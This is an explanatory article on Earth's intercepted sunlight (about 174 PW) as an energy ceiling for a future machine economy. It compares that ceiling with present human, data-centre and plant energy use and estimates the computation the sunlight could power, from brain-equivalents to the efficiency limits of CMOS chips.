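# Earth's sunlight as a limit on a machine civilisation

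## How much sunlight does Earth intercept?

Nearly all the energy that moves through Earth's air, oceans and living things comes from the Sun, and nothing people do on Earth can increase the rate at which it arrives. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see this fixed supply as a future limit. If machines could build more machines and demand for computing kept growing, the machines might eventually need more sunlight than Earth receives, and compete for it with one another and with every living thing that depends on it.

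*The Limits to AIs*, an essay that treats AI systems as a species in evolutionary competition, predicts that they would compete with people for energy and minerals without needing to attack them, and would turn to solar panels because sunlight is the most abundant energy source. An article on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, claims that in something like 100 years computing will need all of the roughly 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the surface. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, call the total the "Solar Ceiling" and regard it as a hard limit for any civilisation that stays on Earth. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would gain if industry moved to space, but anyone can check the geometry behind the ceiling.

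### Power, energy and the 174 petawatts

A watt is a rate of one joule of energy per second, so the total energy delivered depends on how long the power flows. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight*, a square metre facing the Sun above the atmosphere receives about 1,360 watts, and one hour of that power would provide enough energy to run a refrigerator all day. Terawatts (TW, 10¹² watts) and petawatts (PW, 10¹⁵ watts) are more convenient units for a whole planet.

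The derivation needs two measurements, the strength of the sunlight and the size of the Earth. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) sets the standard values that astronomers share, and the IAU's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) puts the strength of sunlight at Earth's average distance at 1,361 watts per square metre, with an uncertainty of about 1 watt. As for size, a sphere blocks exactly as much light as a flat disc of the same radius, which is why its shadow is a circle. With a mean radius of 6,371 km, Earth's disc has an area of

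π × (6.371 × 10⁶ m)² ≈ 1.275 × 10¹⁴ m²,

and the power that crosses it is

1,361 W/m² × 1.275 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W, or about 174 PW.

Earth bulges slightly at the equator, so its outline is not quite a circle. The IAU's equatorial and polar radii give an intercepted power of 173.4 to 173.9 PW, depending on the outline used. Over a year, or about 31.6 million seconds, 174 PW delivers 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules. Nachtrieb and Smith give about the same amount, 5.47 million exajoules (an exajoule, EJ, is 10¹⁸ joules), as does *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020), at 1.5 billion terawatt-hours a year. People now use about 20 TW, less than one part in 8,000 of the supply.

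The 174 PW figure is an annual average. Earth's orbit is slightly elliptical, so the planet intercepts about 180 PW in early January, when it is nearest the Sun, and about 168 PW in early July. The Sun's own output varies by only about 0.1% over its eleven-year cycle.

### Why "195 petawatts each year" is wrong

A reader may also see the claim that Earth receives "195 petawatts each year", which is about 12% too high. The slightly higher values for the strength of sunlight that were accepted before about 2005, and are still in circulation, do not explain the excess. NASA Earth Observatory's *Solar Radiation and Climate Experiment (SORCE)* gives 1,368 watts per square metre, which comes to only 174.4 PW. BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)*, an entry in a database of quantities for biologists, lists 175 PW, calculated from an older value of 1,366 watts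 per square metre and a radius rounded up to 6,400 km. To reach 195 PW, sunlight would have to deliver about 1,530 watts per square metre, or Earth's radius would have to be some 380 km larger. Some estimates made from the ground, before satellites, were that high. Jules Violle estimated 1,700 watts per square metre in 1875, and Charles Abbot's results in the early twentieth century ranged from 1,318 to 1,548. The claim could therefore come from a very old measurement, but an evaluation of 1954 already gave about 1,395 watts per square metre, which makes 178 PW.

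The words "each year" are the worse mistake. A petawatt already measures energy per unit of time, so "petawatts per year" would describe a supply that grew by that much annually, as "gigawatts per year" can describe how fast a country adds power stations. The claim would also be wrong if it meant petawatt-hours, which measure energy, because Earth intercepts 195 petawatt-hours of sunlight in a little over an hour. The total for a year is nearly 8,000 times greater.

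### What happens to the light on the way down

Spread over the whole globe, 1,361 watts per square metre becomes about 340. NASA Earth Observatory explains the factor of four as two halvings. At any moment half the planet is in darkness, and on the lit half most ground meets the light at a slant, which on average halves it again. (A sphere's surface is four times the area of its disc, which is the same fact put more briefly.)

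Then the atmosphere takes its share. The following are global annual averages, and rounding leaves the totals a petawatt short.

| Fate of the light | Watts per m² of Earth's surface | Total (PW) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives at the top of the atmosphere | 340 | 174 |
| Clouds and air reflect it to space | 76 | 39 |
| Clouds and air absorb it | 79 | 40 |
| Reaches land and sea | 185 | 94 |
| – land and sea reflect it | 24 | 12 |
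| – land and sea absorb it | 161 | 82 |

The air and the surface together reflect about 51 PW, or 30% of the sunlight Earth intercepts. That fraction is the planet's albedo. The other 70%, about 120 PW, warms the air, the ground and the oceans, and eventually leaves as infrared radiation. BioNumbers gives nearly the same split, with 31% reflected and 120 PW absorbed.

The fourth row is the important one for planning solar panels. A panel intercepts light before the ground can reflect or absorb it, so all 185 watts per square metre are in principle available, and the 94 PW that reaches the surface is the most that collectors at ground level could receive. This figure is less certain than the 174 PW because satellites can measure what enters and leaves the top of the atmosphere but cannot directly measure what reaches the surface. Climate models' estimates of the average over land range from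 169 to 210 watts per square metre, while measurements from ground stations suggest about 184. An error of about ten watts per square metre would not change any conclusion that follows.

### Why heat is a poor way to use it

Very little of the 120 PW that Earth absorbs does any work. *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* (2022) compares the planet to a power station. The warm surface is the boiler, and the colder upper air, which radiates to space, is the cooling tower. Heat flowing between them drives winds, waves and rain. But the surface, at 288 kelvin, is only about 33 degrees warmer than the upper air, at 255 kelvin. A heat engine's maximum efficiency is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures in kelvin, so the limit here is about 11%. The real atmosphere turns less than 1% of incoming sunlight into motion.

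Wind turbines, wave machines and hydroelectric dams all share a source of less than 2 PW, which comes from the same sunlight, so they cannot add to the supply.

Sunlight can supply much more useful work if it is converted before it turns into heat. It comes from a surface at about 5,800 kelvin, and the same formula, with the Sun as the heat source and the Earth as the heat sink, gives a maximum efficiency of about 95%. Most of that advantage is permanently lost once the ground absorbs the light. A machine civilisation that wanted to live off the 174 PW would therefore need to capture the light first and convert it directly, as leaves do.

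### How much of it a panel can turn into electricity

*Where and How is Entropy Generated in Solar Energy Conversion Systems?* (Liao, 2018) also treats a solar cell as a heat engine, with light instead of steam as its working fluid. Entropy, roughly the disorder that comes with energy and that no engine can destroy, has to leave the cell along with some of the energy, so even a perfect cell would be less than 100% efficient. The limit is lower for an ordinary cell, which has one junction (a boundary between two layers of semiconductor) and a fixed threshold energy set by the material. Photons, or particles of light, pass through without effect if they are below the threshold, while each one above it frees an electron and loses its excess energy as heat. William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated in 1961 that these losses, together with the light that the cell itself must re-emit, leave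 about a third of the energy in ordinary sunlight for electricity.

Stacking several junctions, each tuned to a different band of colours, raises the limit. An infinite stack could convert 86.8% of fully concentrated sunlight and somewhat under 70% of unconcentrated sunlight. Concentration requires lenses or mirrors aimed at the Sun, which gather little of the scattered light that arrives through cloud. Laboratory cells with six junctions have passed 47% under concentrated light and 39% without it. Good commercial panels, which also have to be cheap, convert about 22%.

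Usable sunlight, meaning the electric power that panels on Earth could deliver, then follows from a multiplication. Land covers about 1.49 × 10¹⁴ square metres:

1.49 × 10¹⁴ m² × 184 W/m² × 0.22 ≈ 6 PW.

For the whole surface of the planet, oceans included, the sum is

5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² × 185 W/m² × 0.22 ≈ 21 PW,

and at 30% efficiency it would be 28 PW. A fair range for a planet covered in panels is thus 20 to 30 PW, between an eighth and a sixth of what Earth intercepts. If every panel matched the best laboratory cell for plain daylight, the total would come to about 37 PW, and the infinite stack would give perhaps 65.

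These sums slightly overstate the panels' output. Manufacturers rate cells in bright light at 25 °C, and a hot, dusty or dimly lit panel delivers less. Wires and power converters lose a few per cent more. Tilting panels toward the Sun does not make up the difference, because a tilted panel collects more light but casts a longer shadow, and on a planet with no gaps between panels that shadow falls on another panel.

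Physics makes some losses unavoidable. Every collector on the ground loses energy to night, slanting light, cloud and air, and even an infinite stack of cells would fail to convert about a third of the daylight it receives. The gap between 22% efficiency and that limit is an engineering problem, as are losses to dust, heat and wiring. Engineers may well close much of the gap, since laboratory cells have already covered more than a third of it. Nachtrieb and Smith assume perfect efficiency and the full disc of the Earth for their ceiling, which is legitimate for an upper bound. With today's panels, however, the electricity would run out at about an eighth of their figure, so a quantity that grows by doubling would reach the limit three doublings sooner.

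Estimates vary much more on how much of the surface anyone would cover, which depends on choice and cost. Penn State's course page *Solar Energy Potential and Utilization* starts from 171.5 PW, subtracts 30% for reflection, counts only the 30% of the planet above sea level, and gets 36 PW of sunlight on land. It then halves the area to spare forests and exclude ice. The 36 PW is about a third too high because the calculation doesn't subtract the light that the atmosphere absorbs. Halving the 27 PW that reaches land leaves about 14 PW of sunlight, from which commercial panels would make 3 PW of electricity.

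More practical studies give even lower limits. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* lists about ten assessments of solar, wind and hydropower, some of which put the upper limit in the thousands to tens of thousands of exajoules a year. Ten thousand exajoules a year is about 0.3 PW, a twentieth of the all-land figure. Most of that gap probably comes from area, since output is directly proportional to the surface people are willing to use for it, according to the paper. These studies estimate what a society with farms, forests and cities would build. A machine economy with other priorities might build more, and for that case the 6 PW and 20 to 30 PW figures are better guides.

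### The Kardashev scale

Writers on the far future often measure civilisations by the power they command, following the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who proposed three types in 1964. His Type I used about as much power as humanity did at the time, about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II would use the whole output of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. Later authors raised the threshold for Type I, which now usually means a civilisation that commands all the energy available on its planet. Nachtrieb and Smith use the term in that sense.

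The American astronomer Carl Sagan filled in the gaps between the types with a formula:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts. Type I falls at 10¹⁶ watts, Type II at 10²⁶ and Type III at 10³⁶. These are round numbers chosen for convenience, and the first is only about a seventeenth of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Each tenth of a point stands for a tenfold increase in power.

Humanity uses about 20 TW, which corresponds to 0.73 on the Kardashev scale. Covering all of Earth's land with commercial solar panels would raise this to 0.98, just short of Type I, and covering both land and sea would raise it to between 1.03 and 1.05. Using all 174 PW of sunlight that Earth intercepts, with no losses, would bring it to 1.12. The Sun's total output corresponds to 2.06, so sunlight falling on Earth could power only a small part of the rise from Type I to Type II.

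## How much energy do people, computers and living things use today?

Energy agencies count fuel in exajoules and electricity in terawatt-hours (TWh), while ecologists count plant growth in tonnes of carbon. All three are amounts per year, so each can be converted to an average power and compared with the 174 PW of sunlight. One exajoule a year is 31.7 GW, and one terawatt-hour a year is 0.114 GW. A billion tonnes of carbon a year, stored as plant matter, is about 1.24 TW.

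| User | Average power | Share of intercepted sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| World energy supply, 2025 | 19 TW | 1 part in 9,100 |
| – electricity generated | 3.7 TW | 1 part in 47,000 |
| – electricity from solar panels | 0.32 TW | 1 part in 540,000 |
| Data centres, 2025 | 0.055 TW | 1 part in 3.1 million |
| Data centres, 2030 (projected) | 0.11 TW | 1 part in 1.6 million |
| Plants and plankton, energy stored | 130 TW | 1 part in 1,300 |

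### People

The usual reference for human energy use is the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), a yearly set of tables that the oil company BP used to publish. World supply in 2025 was 600.31 EJ, 1.7% more than the year before:

600.31 × 10¹⁸ J ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³ W, or 19 TW.

This total covers only energy that people buy and sell. The firewood, charcoal and dung that households gather add roughly another terawatt, so the round figure is 20 TW.

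People share this energy very unevenly. Supply per person was 270 gigajoules a year in the United States, equivalent to a continuous 8.6 kilowatts. In eastern Africa it was 4.5 gigajoules, or about 140 watts, not much more than the roughly 100 watts a human body gets from food. If all 8.2 billion people used as much as Americans do, the total would be about 70 TW, only one part in 2,500 of the sunlight.

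Very little of the 19 TW that people use comes from the sunlight reaching Earth today. Oil, coal and gas supply 86% of the total, and their energy comes from plants and plankton that grew millions of years ago. Nuclear power doesn't depend on sunlight. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels would be people's first large use of the 174 PW of incoming sunlight to run machines.

People would need considerably less than 19 TW if today's transport, heating and industry ran on electricity from solar panels. In a foreword to the review, the energy think tank Ember estimates that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as heat, and that an electric vehicle needs less than a third of the energy of one with a combustion engine.

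Electricity is already a growing part of the supply. Power stations of all kinds generated 32,202 TWh in 2025:

32,202 × 10¹² Wh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 3.7 × 10¹² W, or 3.7 TW.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, counts electricity consumed rather than generated and gets a lower figure. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports the agency's figure of 28,200 TWh, or 3.2 TW, for 2025 and its forecast of 33,600 TWh for 2030. Most of the difference is probably electricity that power stations use themselves or that power lines lose.

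Solar panels generated 2,811 TWh, or 8.7% of the world's electricity:

2,811 × 10¹² Wh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 3.2 × 10¹¹ W, or 0.32 TW.

Solar panels that convert about a fifth of the sunlight they receive need about 1.6 TW of it to produce 0.32 TW of electricity. That output is about one part in 19,000 of the 6 PW that commercial panels could deliver if they covered all the land on Earth.

Solar power makes up only 1.7% of the world's total energy supply, but this percentage depends on an accounting rule. The Energy Institute counts solar power as the electricity that leaves the panel, but counts nuclear power as the heat used to make electricity, which is about three times as much energy as the electricity itself. Nuclear plants therefore account for 5.2% of the total, although they generated barely more electricity than solar panels in 2025.

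Builders added a record 511 GW of rated solar capacity in 2025, and solar output grew by 30%. The world's average solar output rose by only about 74 GW, because night, cloud and low sun limit what panels produce and many of the new panels ran for only part of the year.

### Data centres and AI

Statistics on computing mostly cover data centres, the buildings full of servers that run online services and AI models, and leave out phones and personal computers. The IEA's estimate for 2024, as Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports, was 415 TWh, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity consumption. For 2025 the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh, a rise of 17%:

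485 × 10¹² Wh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁰ W, or 55 GW.

That is about 0.3% of the energy people use. Solar generation grew by about 650 TWh in 2025, more than the total consumption of the world's data centres.

Other counts are much higher. The data company S&P Global, in a table published by the Energy Institute, estimates that data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, an average of 90 GW. S&P starts from the capacity installed in 47 countries. Operators seldom run all their equipment at full power, so this method may overstate how much electricity data centres use. Even if S&P is right, they use one part in 1.9 million of the sunlight.

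AI's share is harder to estimate because data centres also run many other kinds of software, but the IEA's projections allow a rough figure. The agency expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. It also expects them to account for about 75% of the growth in all data-centre consumption over the rest of the decade, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Total growth is 465 TWh in one of the agency's recent projections and 515 TWh in the other, so AI-focused centres would add about 350 to 385 TWh. A tripling adds twice the starting amount, so these centres would have used about 175 to 195 TWh in 2025. This is 20 to 22 GW, a little under two-fifths of the data-centre total and about one part in eight million of the sunlight.

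The estimate of 175 to 195 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2025 is consistent with the IEA's growth figures. The agency found that these centres' electricity use grew by 50% that year, which would mean an increase of 58 to 65 TWh, within the 70 TWh increase for all data centres. A total above 210 TWh would mean that use in the rest of the sector had fallen. The estimate is still rough because it combines two editions of the agency's projections and some AI work runs in ordinary data centres.

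The IEA first projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. Its newer *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects 1,000 TWh, an average of 114 GW. Consumption is rising even though the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If people replaced every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video, working through long chains of reasoning and carrying out multi-step tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than such a query, and these uses are spreading quickly.

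AI might affect energy use more through the wider economy than through its own servers. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4%. As a share of today's supply, that would be 0.2 to 0.8 TW, several times what data centres use now. But the agency also thinks that known uses of AI could save more than 13 EJ a year by then, or about 0.4 TW, if enough companies adopted them. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

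### What holds data centres back

The most immediate obstacle to data-centre growth is the electricity grid. Asianet Newsable reports that developers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data-centre capacity than the local grids can support, and the IEA expects that some of it will never be built. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) describes record queues for grid connections, which can leave customers without power even where there are enough power stations to supply them.

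Some American developers are trying to avoid the queue by building gas-fired power stations on site. About one-fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. But gas turbines are scarce too, after orders rose by 70% in 2025. A site that relies on its own supply also needs 30 to 70% more generating equipment than its demand alone would require, partly because the load from AI servers can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030.

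Chips are also in short supply, because manufacturers cannot keep up with orders for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, or for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Money could become another limit. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expects them to spend 75% more in 2026, which is too much for them to fund from their own balance sheets. Construction therefore depends on whether investors still expect good returns. It also depends on whether local communities accept new data centres, which some oppose.

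Sunlight is not one of these constraints, since even the newer projection for 2030 is less than one part in 50,000 of what panels on all the world's land could deliver. Investment can remove the present constraints within years, so the IEA sees a chance of faster growth after 2030. The agency tracks 93 data centres designed for AI, and their estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026. It should reach about 50 GW when all of them are complete.

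### Plants and plankton

Living things use far more energy than people or computers do, but the amount depends on what counts as use. Only about half of the energy in the sunlight that falls on a leaf is at wavelengths its chlorophyll can absorb, and the leaf reflects some of that or lets it through. The light it absorbs drives the reactions that make sugar, with most of the energy turning to heat along the way. In strong sun, the leaf actively sheds part of the absorbed energy as heat to prevent damage. The plant then burns roughly half of its sugar to stay alive and turns the rest into new leaves, wood and roots. Ecologists call this remainder net primary production, and nearly all animals, fungi and microbes live on it.

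Plants absorb much less light than falls on them, and they store much less energy than they absorb. Ecologists have the best estimates for stored energy, which they measure as carbon.

Clamons's *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* gathers estimates for wild land plants and for life in the sea, each about 50 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Crops, timber and grazing land add another 8 billion. The land figures come from a 2007 study by Helmut Haberl and colleagues, who fed satellite data into a model of how carbon and water move between plants, soil and air. For the sea, researchers combine many local measurements of oxygen, carbon isotopes and the glow of chlorophyll. The total is close to a widely used estimate of 105 billion tonnes, 56 billion on land and 49 billion in the sea, which Christopher Field and colleagues published in *Science* in 1998.

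The energy content of glucose, the sugar that photosynthesis makes, provides the conversion to watts. Burning one mole of glucose releases about 2,800 kilojoules, and the six carbon atoms in each molecule make up 72 grams of that mole, so each gram of carbon carries about 39 kilojoules. Dry wood gives nearly the same answer, since it holds about 20 kilojoules per gram and is half carbon. Then

105 × 10¹⁵ g × 39,000 J/g ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁴ W, or 130 TW.

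Plants and plankton store energy about seven times as fast as people use it, and more than 2,000 times as fast as data centres use it.

Clamons gives a much lower figure. He converts the 8 billion tonnes of carbon from managed land into 1,700 GW, but at 39 kilojoules per gram of carbon the result is 9,900 GW. The two differ by a factor of almost six, the number of carbon atoms in a glucose molecule, so he probably divided by six one time too many.

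Clamons's figures for absorbed light have the same problem. He assumes that plants store 10% of the light energy they absorb, and gets 240 TW of absorbed light for all wild plants and plankton. At the same efficiency, storing 130 TW requires absorbing 1,300 TW, or 1.3 PW. The true figure is higher, probably several petawatts, because 10% is a theoretical maximum that real plants do not reach.

The land receives about 27 PW of sunlight, and plants there store some 70 TW, or 0.26% of it. The sea receives about 67 PW, and plankton store 60 TW, or 0.09%. These averages include deserts, ice and light that the water absorbs before it reaches plankton. Casey Handmer, one of three experts who reviewed Clamons's article, estimates that the best plants in the best conditions store about 1%. In most places, a lack of water or nutrients, rather than light, keeps the figure lower.

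Life needs more sunlight than the 130 TW it stores. An average square metre of land receives 184 watts of sunlight, of which plants store about half a watt as plant matter, but a machine covering that square metre would block all 184 watts.

### How much plant growth people already take

People harvest about 14% of what grows on land, as crops, timber and grazing. This harvest contains 8 billion tonnes of carbon and carries 9.9 TW. Clamons adds 30% for the growth of farming since 2007, which would bring the total to about 13 TW. Oil and gas together supply a comparable 11 TW, but most of the harvest feeds people and livestock.

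The corrected conversion also changes one of Clamons's comparisons. He finds that farming absorbs about as much sunlight as solar panels would need to meet the world's electricity demand, roughly 20 TW each. With the factor of six restored, farming absorbs closer to 130 TW, about seven times what the panels would need. His estimate that human use of sunlight equals about a tenth of wild photosynthesis still holds, because the error affects farmed and wild plants equally.

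People reduce plant growth as well as harvesting plants. A car park prevents growth, and a field may produce less plant matter than the forest it replaced. Ecologists therefore use a broader measure, human appropriation of net primary production, which counts harvests, the growth that land use prevents, and the vegetation that burns in fires people cause. Haberl and colleagues estimated the total at 15.6 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or 24% of what plants on land would produce if people did not use the land. A little over half was harvest, 40% was lost growth, and fires made up the rest.

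At 39 kilojoules per gram, 15.6 billion tonnes of carbon is about 19 TW, which happens to equal the world's entire supply of traded energy. That is about 0.011% of all the sunlight Earth intercepts. Jonathan Burbaum, another of the article's reviewers, objected to such comparisons because dividing by all the sunlight makes the human share look tiny. His objection is fair, since people have appropriated about a quarter of the land's potential plant growth while using almost none of the sunlight.

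## How much computation could the sunlight run?

A power budget of 10 PW keeps the arithmetic simple. It is about 6% of the sunlight Earth intercepts, 500 times the power people use and about 180,000 times what data centres use. It is also Sagan's threshold for a Type I civilisation. Commercial solar panels would have to cover about half of Earth's surface to deliver it.

The rest is one multiplication:

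operations per second = power in watts × operations per joule.

An operation here usually means a floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers computers use for fractions. Present chips perform about a trillion operations per joule, and the laws of thermodynamics would allow at least a hundred thousand times more.

### Today's chips

The Rubin is the newest accelerator (a processor built for AI) from the chip company NVIDIA. The company's specifications describe a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubins. The site's peak rate is 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 7 × 10²⁰ on 8-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10²¹ on 4-bit numbers. At 100 MW, these rates equal 1.6, 7 and 14 trillion operations per joule. Shorter numbers are less precise but take less energy to multiply, and many AI models tolerate the imprecision.

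Real systems do worse, partly because cooling also takes electricity. The site's 100 MW comes to 2.5 kW per Rubin chip, and the chip alone draws 1.8 to 2.3 kW, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026). That leaves enough power for the servers around the chip but little for cooling. Sharma estimates that a typical data centre uses 1.2 to 1.5 times as much power in total as its computing equipment does.

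Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. A forum discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, assumes that they reach 40% of their peak rate during training. At 40% of peak, with total consumption 1.3 times that of the equipment, a Rubin site would perform about 0.5 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, or 2 trillion 8-bit ones. Sharma's own round figure of 1 trillion lies between the two, and it gives

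10¹⁶ W × 10¹² operations/J = 10²⁸ operations per second.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably had the largest training run with a published estimate, at nearly 10²⁷ operations according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). OpenAI does not publish the number, but estimates for other large models are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, listed about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, and the forum discussion suggests about 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. At 10²⁸ operations per second, machines running on 10 PW would do all of Astra's training arithmetic in a tenth of a second.

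Reports of how OpenAI trained Astra provide a second estimate that doesn't depend on a count of operations. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) describes 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common accelerators) running for 90 to 120 days in Abilene, Texas. It also calculates that 400,000 GPUs of the generation before Rubin would draw about 1.2 GW, including cooling. If Astra's chips drew a quarter of that, the run took between 2.3 and 3.1 × 10¹⁵ joules, which 10 PW delivers in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. This agrees with the first estimate to within a factor of about three.

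In practice, nobody could train one model that fast. Training is a long series of steps in which the chips exchange results before going on, and light takes 0.07 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth. This much computation would better suit many separate models. It is enough arithmetic for ten Astra-sized training runs every second, or about 300 million a year.

The sunlight could also run trained models, which produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses a mid-range figure of 0.0005 watt-hours, or 1.8 joules, per token. At that rate, 10 PW could produce 5.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens per second. That is about 680,000 tokens per second for every person alive, or the length of about five novels at three-quarters of a word per token.

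### The brain

Human brains think on much less power than this. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so

10¹⁶ W ÷ 20 W = 5 × 10¹⁴,

and 10 PW could power 500 trillion brain-equivalents, hypothetical machines that do one brain's work on one brain's power. That is about 61,000 for each person alive, or 47,000 if the machines needed the same cooling and other overhead as a data centre.

This figure does not depend on estimates of how much computation a brain does, because the brain uses 20 watts whichever estimate is right. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and they matter for judging how much more efficient chips must become to match the brain.

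Most estimates of the brain's computation start with synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass electrical pulses to one another, and count each pulse that crosses a synapse as one operation. *More than MACs* (2025) assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.7 pulses per second, which gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Sharma's range is higher, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. The higher estimates add the processing in dendrites, the branching fibres where a neuron combines its inputs, and then slower chemical signals and the activity of glial cells, which support the neurons. Researchers disagree about how much of this activity is computation and how much just keeps the tissue working.

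Dividing estimates of the brain's operations per second by its 20 watts gives 3.5 trillion to 5,000 trillion operations per joule. At the low end, Rubin's peak rates for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers make it more efficient than the brain, although most of the 170 accelerators surveyed in *More than MACs* were less efficient. At the high end, the brain is thousands of times more efficient than any chip in actual use. Sharma's central value of 10¹⁶ operations per second implies that today's hardware needs about 10 kW to match one brain. On that estimate, 10 PW would run the computation of a trillion brains, 500 times fewer than if chips needed only 20 watts per brain. Equal computation would not guarantee equal ability, which also depends on the software.

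### Carl Shulman's budget per person

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how AI could change the economy, uses the brain's 20 watts to estimate what a machine economy on Earth could provide for each person. He supposes that it harvests 5 to 10% of the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, or 8.7 to 17 PW. Dividing the lower figure by the world's population gives

8.7 × 10¹⁵ W ÷ 8.2 × 10⁹ people ≈ 1.1 × 10⁶ W.

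That is about a million watts per person, over 400 times the present average. It would run 50,000 brain-equivalents at 20 watts each, or 10,000 human-sized robots at 100 watts each, roughly what a human body uses. Either use would take all the power, so a real economy would have to divide it between them.

Shulman then prices this work at today's wages. A machine that works all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans earn or exceed, does $876,000 worth of work. Fifty thousand of them do about $44 billion worth, which Shulman rounds up to more than $50 billion a year for each person on Earth. The figure conveys how much labour there would be, but nobody would pay $100 an hour for it if every person had 50,000 such workers. Shulman's history of computing shows why. Clerks once did arithmetic for a living, and machines now do billions of times as much of it,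 but its value did not rise in proportion because the other things an economy needs did not multiply too.

The energy part of the estimate is reasonable, if generous. Even the lower figure, 5% of Earth's sunlight, is more than the 6 PW that today's panels could deliver if they covered all the world's land. Reaching it would require panels at sea or panels that are about 32% efficient.

The larger assumption is that machines will match biology's efficiency. Shulman correctly argues that this must be physically possible, because brains already do it. But brains are made of living cells, so their existence does not prove that a factory can make something equally efficient out of silicon. On today's hardware, using Sharma's central estimate, a million watts would run the computation of 100 brains instead of 50,000. At that efficiency, the sunlight could still support a hundred times as much thinking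 as the whole human population does, assuming the software was as good.

### The limit of present transistors

Whether silicon can close the gap depends on how much further ordinary chips can improve. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the least energy an operation could use in CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors, and where that energy would go.

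Some of the energy goes into transistors, which are switches that lose their stored energy as heat when they change state. Ho and colleagues put the minimum loss per change of state between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the number of changes in a 4-bit operation between 30 and 3,000. The estimate of 30 is for a bare multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which change state at a time, while the estimate of 3,000 allows for the circuits that control it.

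The rest goes into the wires between transistors. A wire takes up charge when its voltage rises, and the chip loses that energy too when the signal changes. Together the two losses are

E = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²),

where capacitance is the amount of charge that a wire takes up per volt. Capacitance per metre has barely changed for more than a decade, so most of the remaining gains would have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages. The most optimistic values in the model are wires of 12.5 nanometres, against about 240 today, and 0.1 volts, against about 0.7.

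Ho and colleagues drew random values from all these ranges many times and calculated the result. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five in either direction. Multiplying numbers that are four times as long takes about 16 times the energy, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip in 2023. On 10 PW, chips at this limit would perform

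10¹⁶ W × 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations/J = 2.9 × 10³⁰ operations per second,

and would get through Astra's training arithmetic in a third of a millisecond.

The result supports Shulman's assumption. On 20 watts, a chip at the limit would perform about 9 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second, close to the highest estimate for the brain. Four bits is also about the precision that some researchers attribute to the brain's operations. Machines might therefore match the brain without a new kind of transistor.

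They would have to get very close to the limit, though, and the model underestimates the energy used for memory because it includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. Today, fetching a single bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so fetching a 16-bit number takes 80, while the operation itself takes about 0.15. Designers reduce the memory energy per operation by using each number many times each time they fetch it. The brain mostly avoids these transfers, since synapses both store and process information.

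Chips could become about 180 times more efficient than Rubin at its peak rate for 16-bit numbers, and 340 times for 4-bit ones, before reaching the limit. These gains amount to 7.5 and 8.4 doublings. The efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). If that continued, chips would reach the limit in the early 2040s, give or take about five years because of uncertainty in the model.

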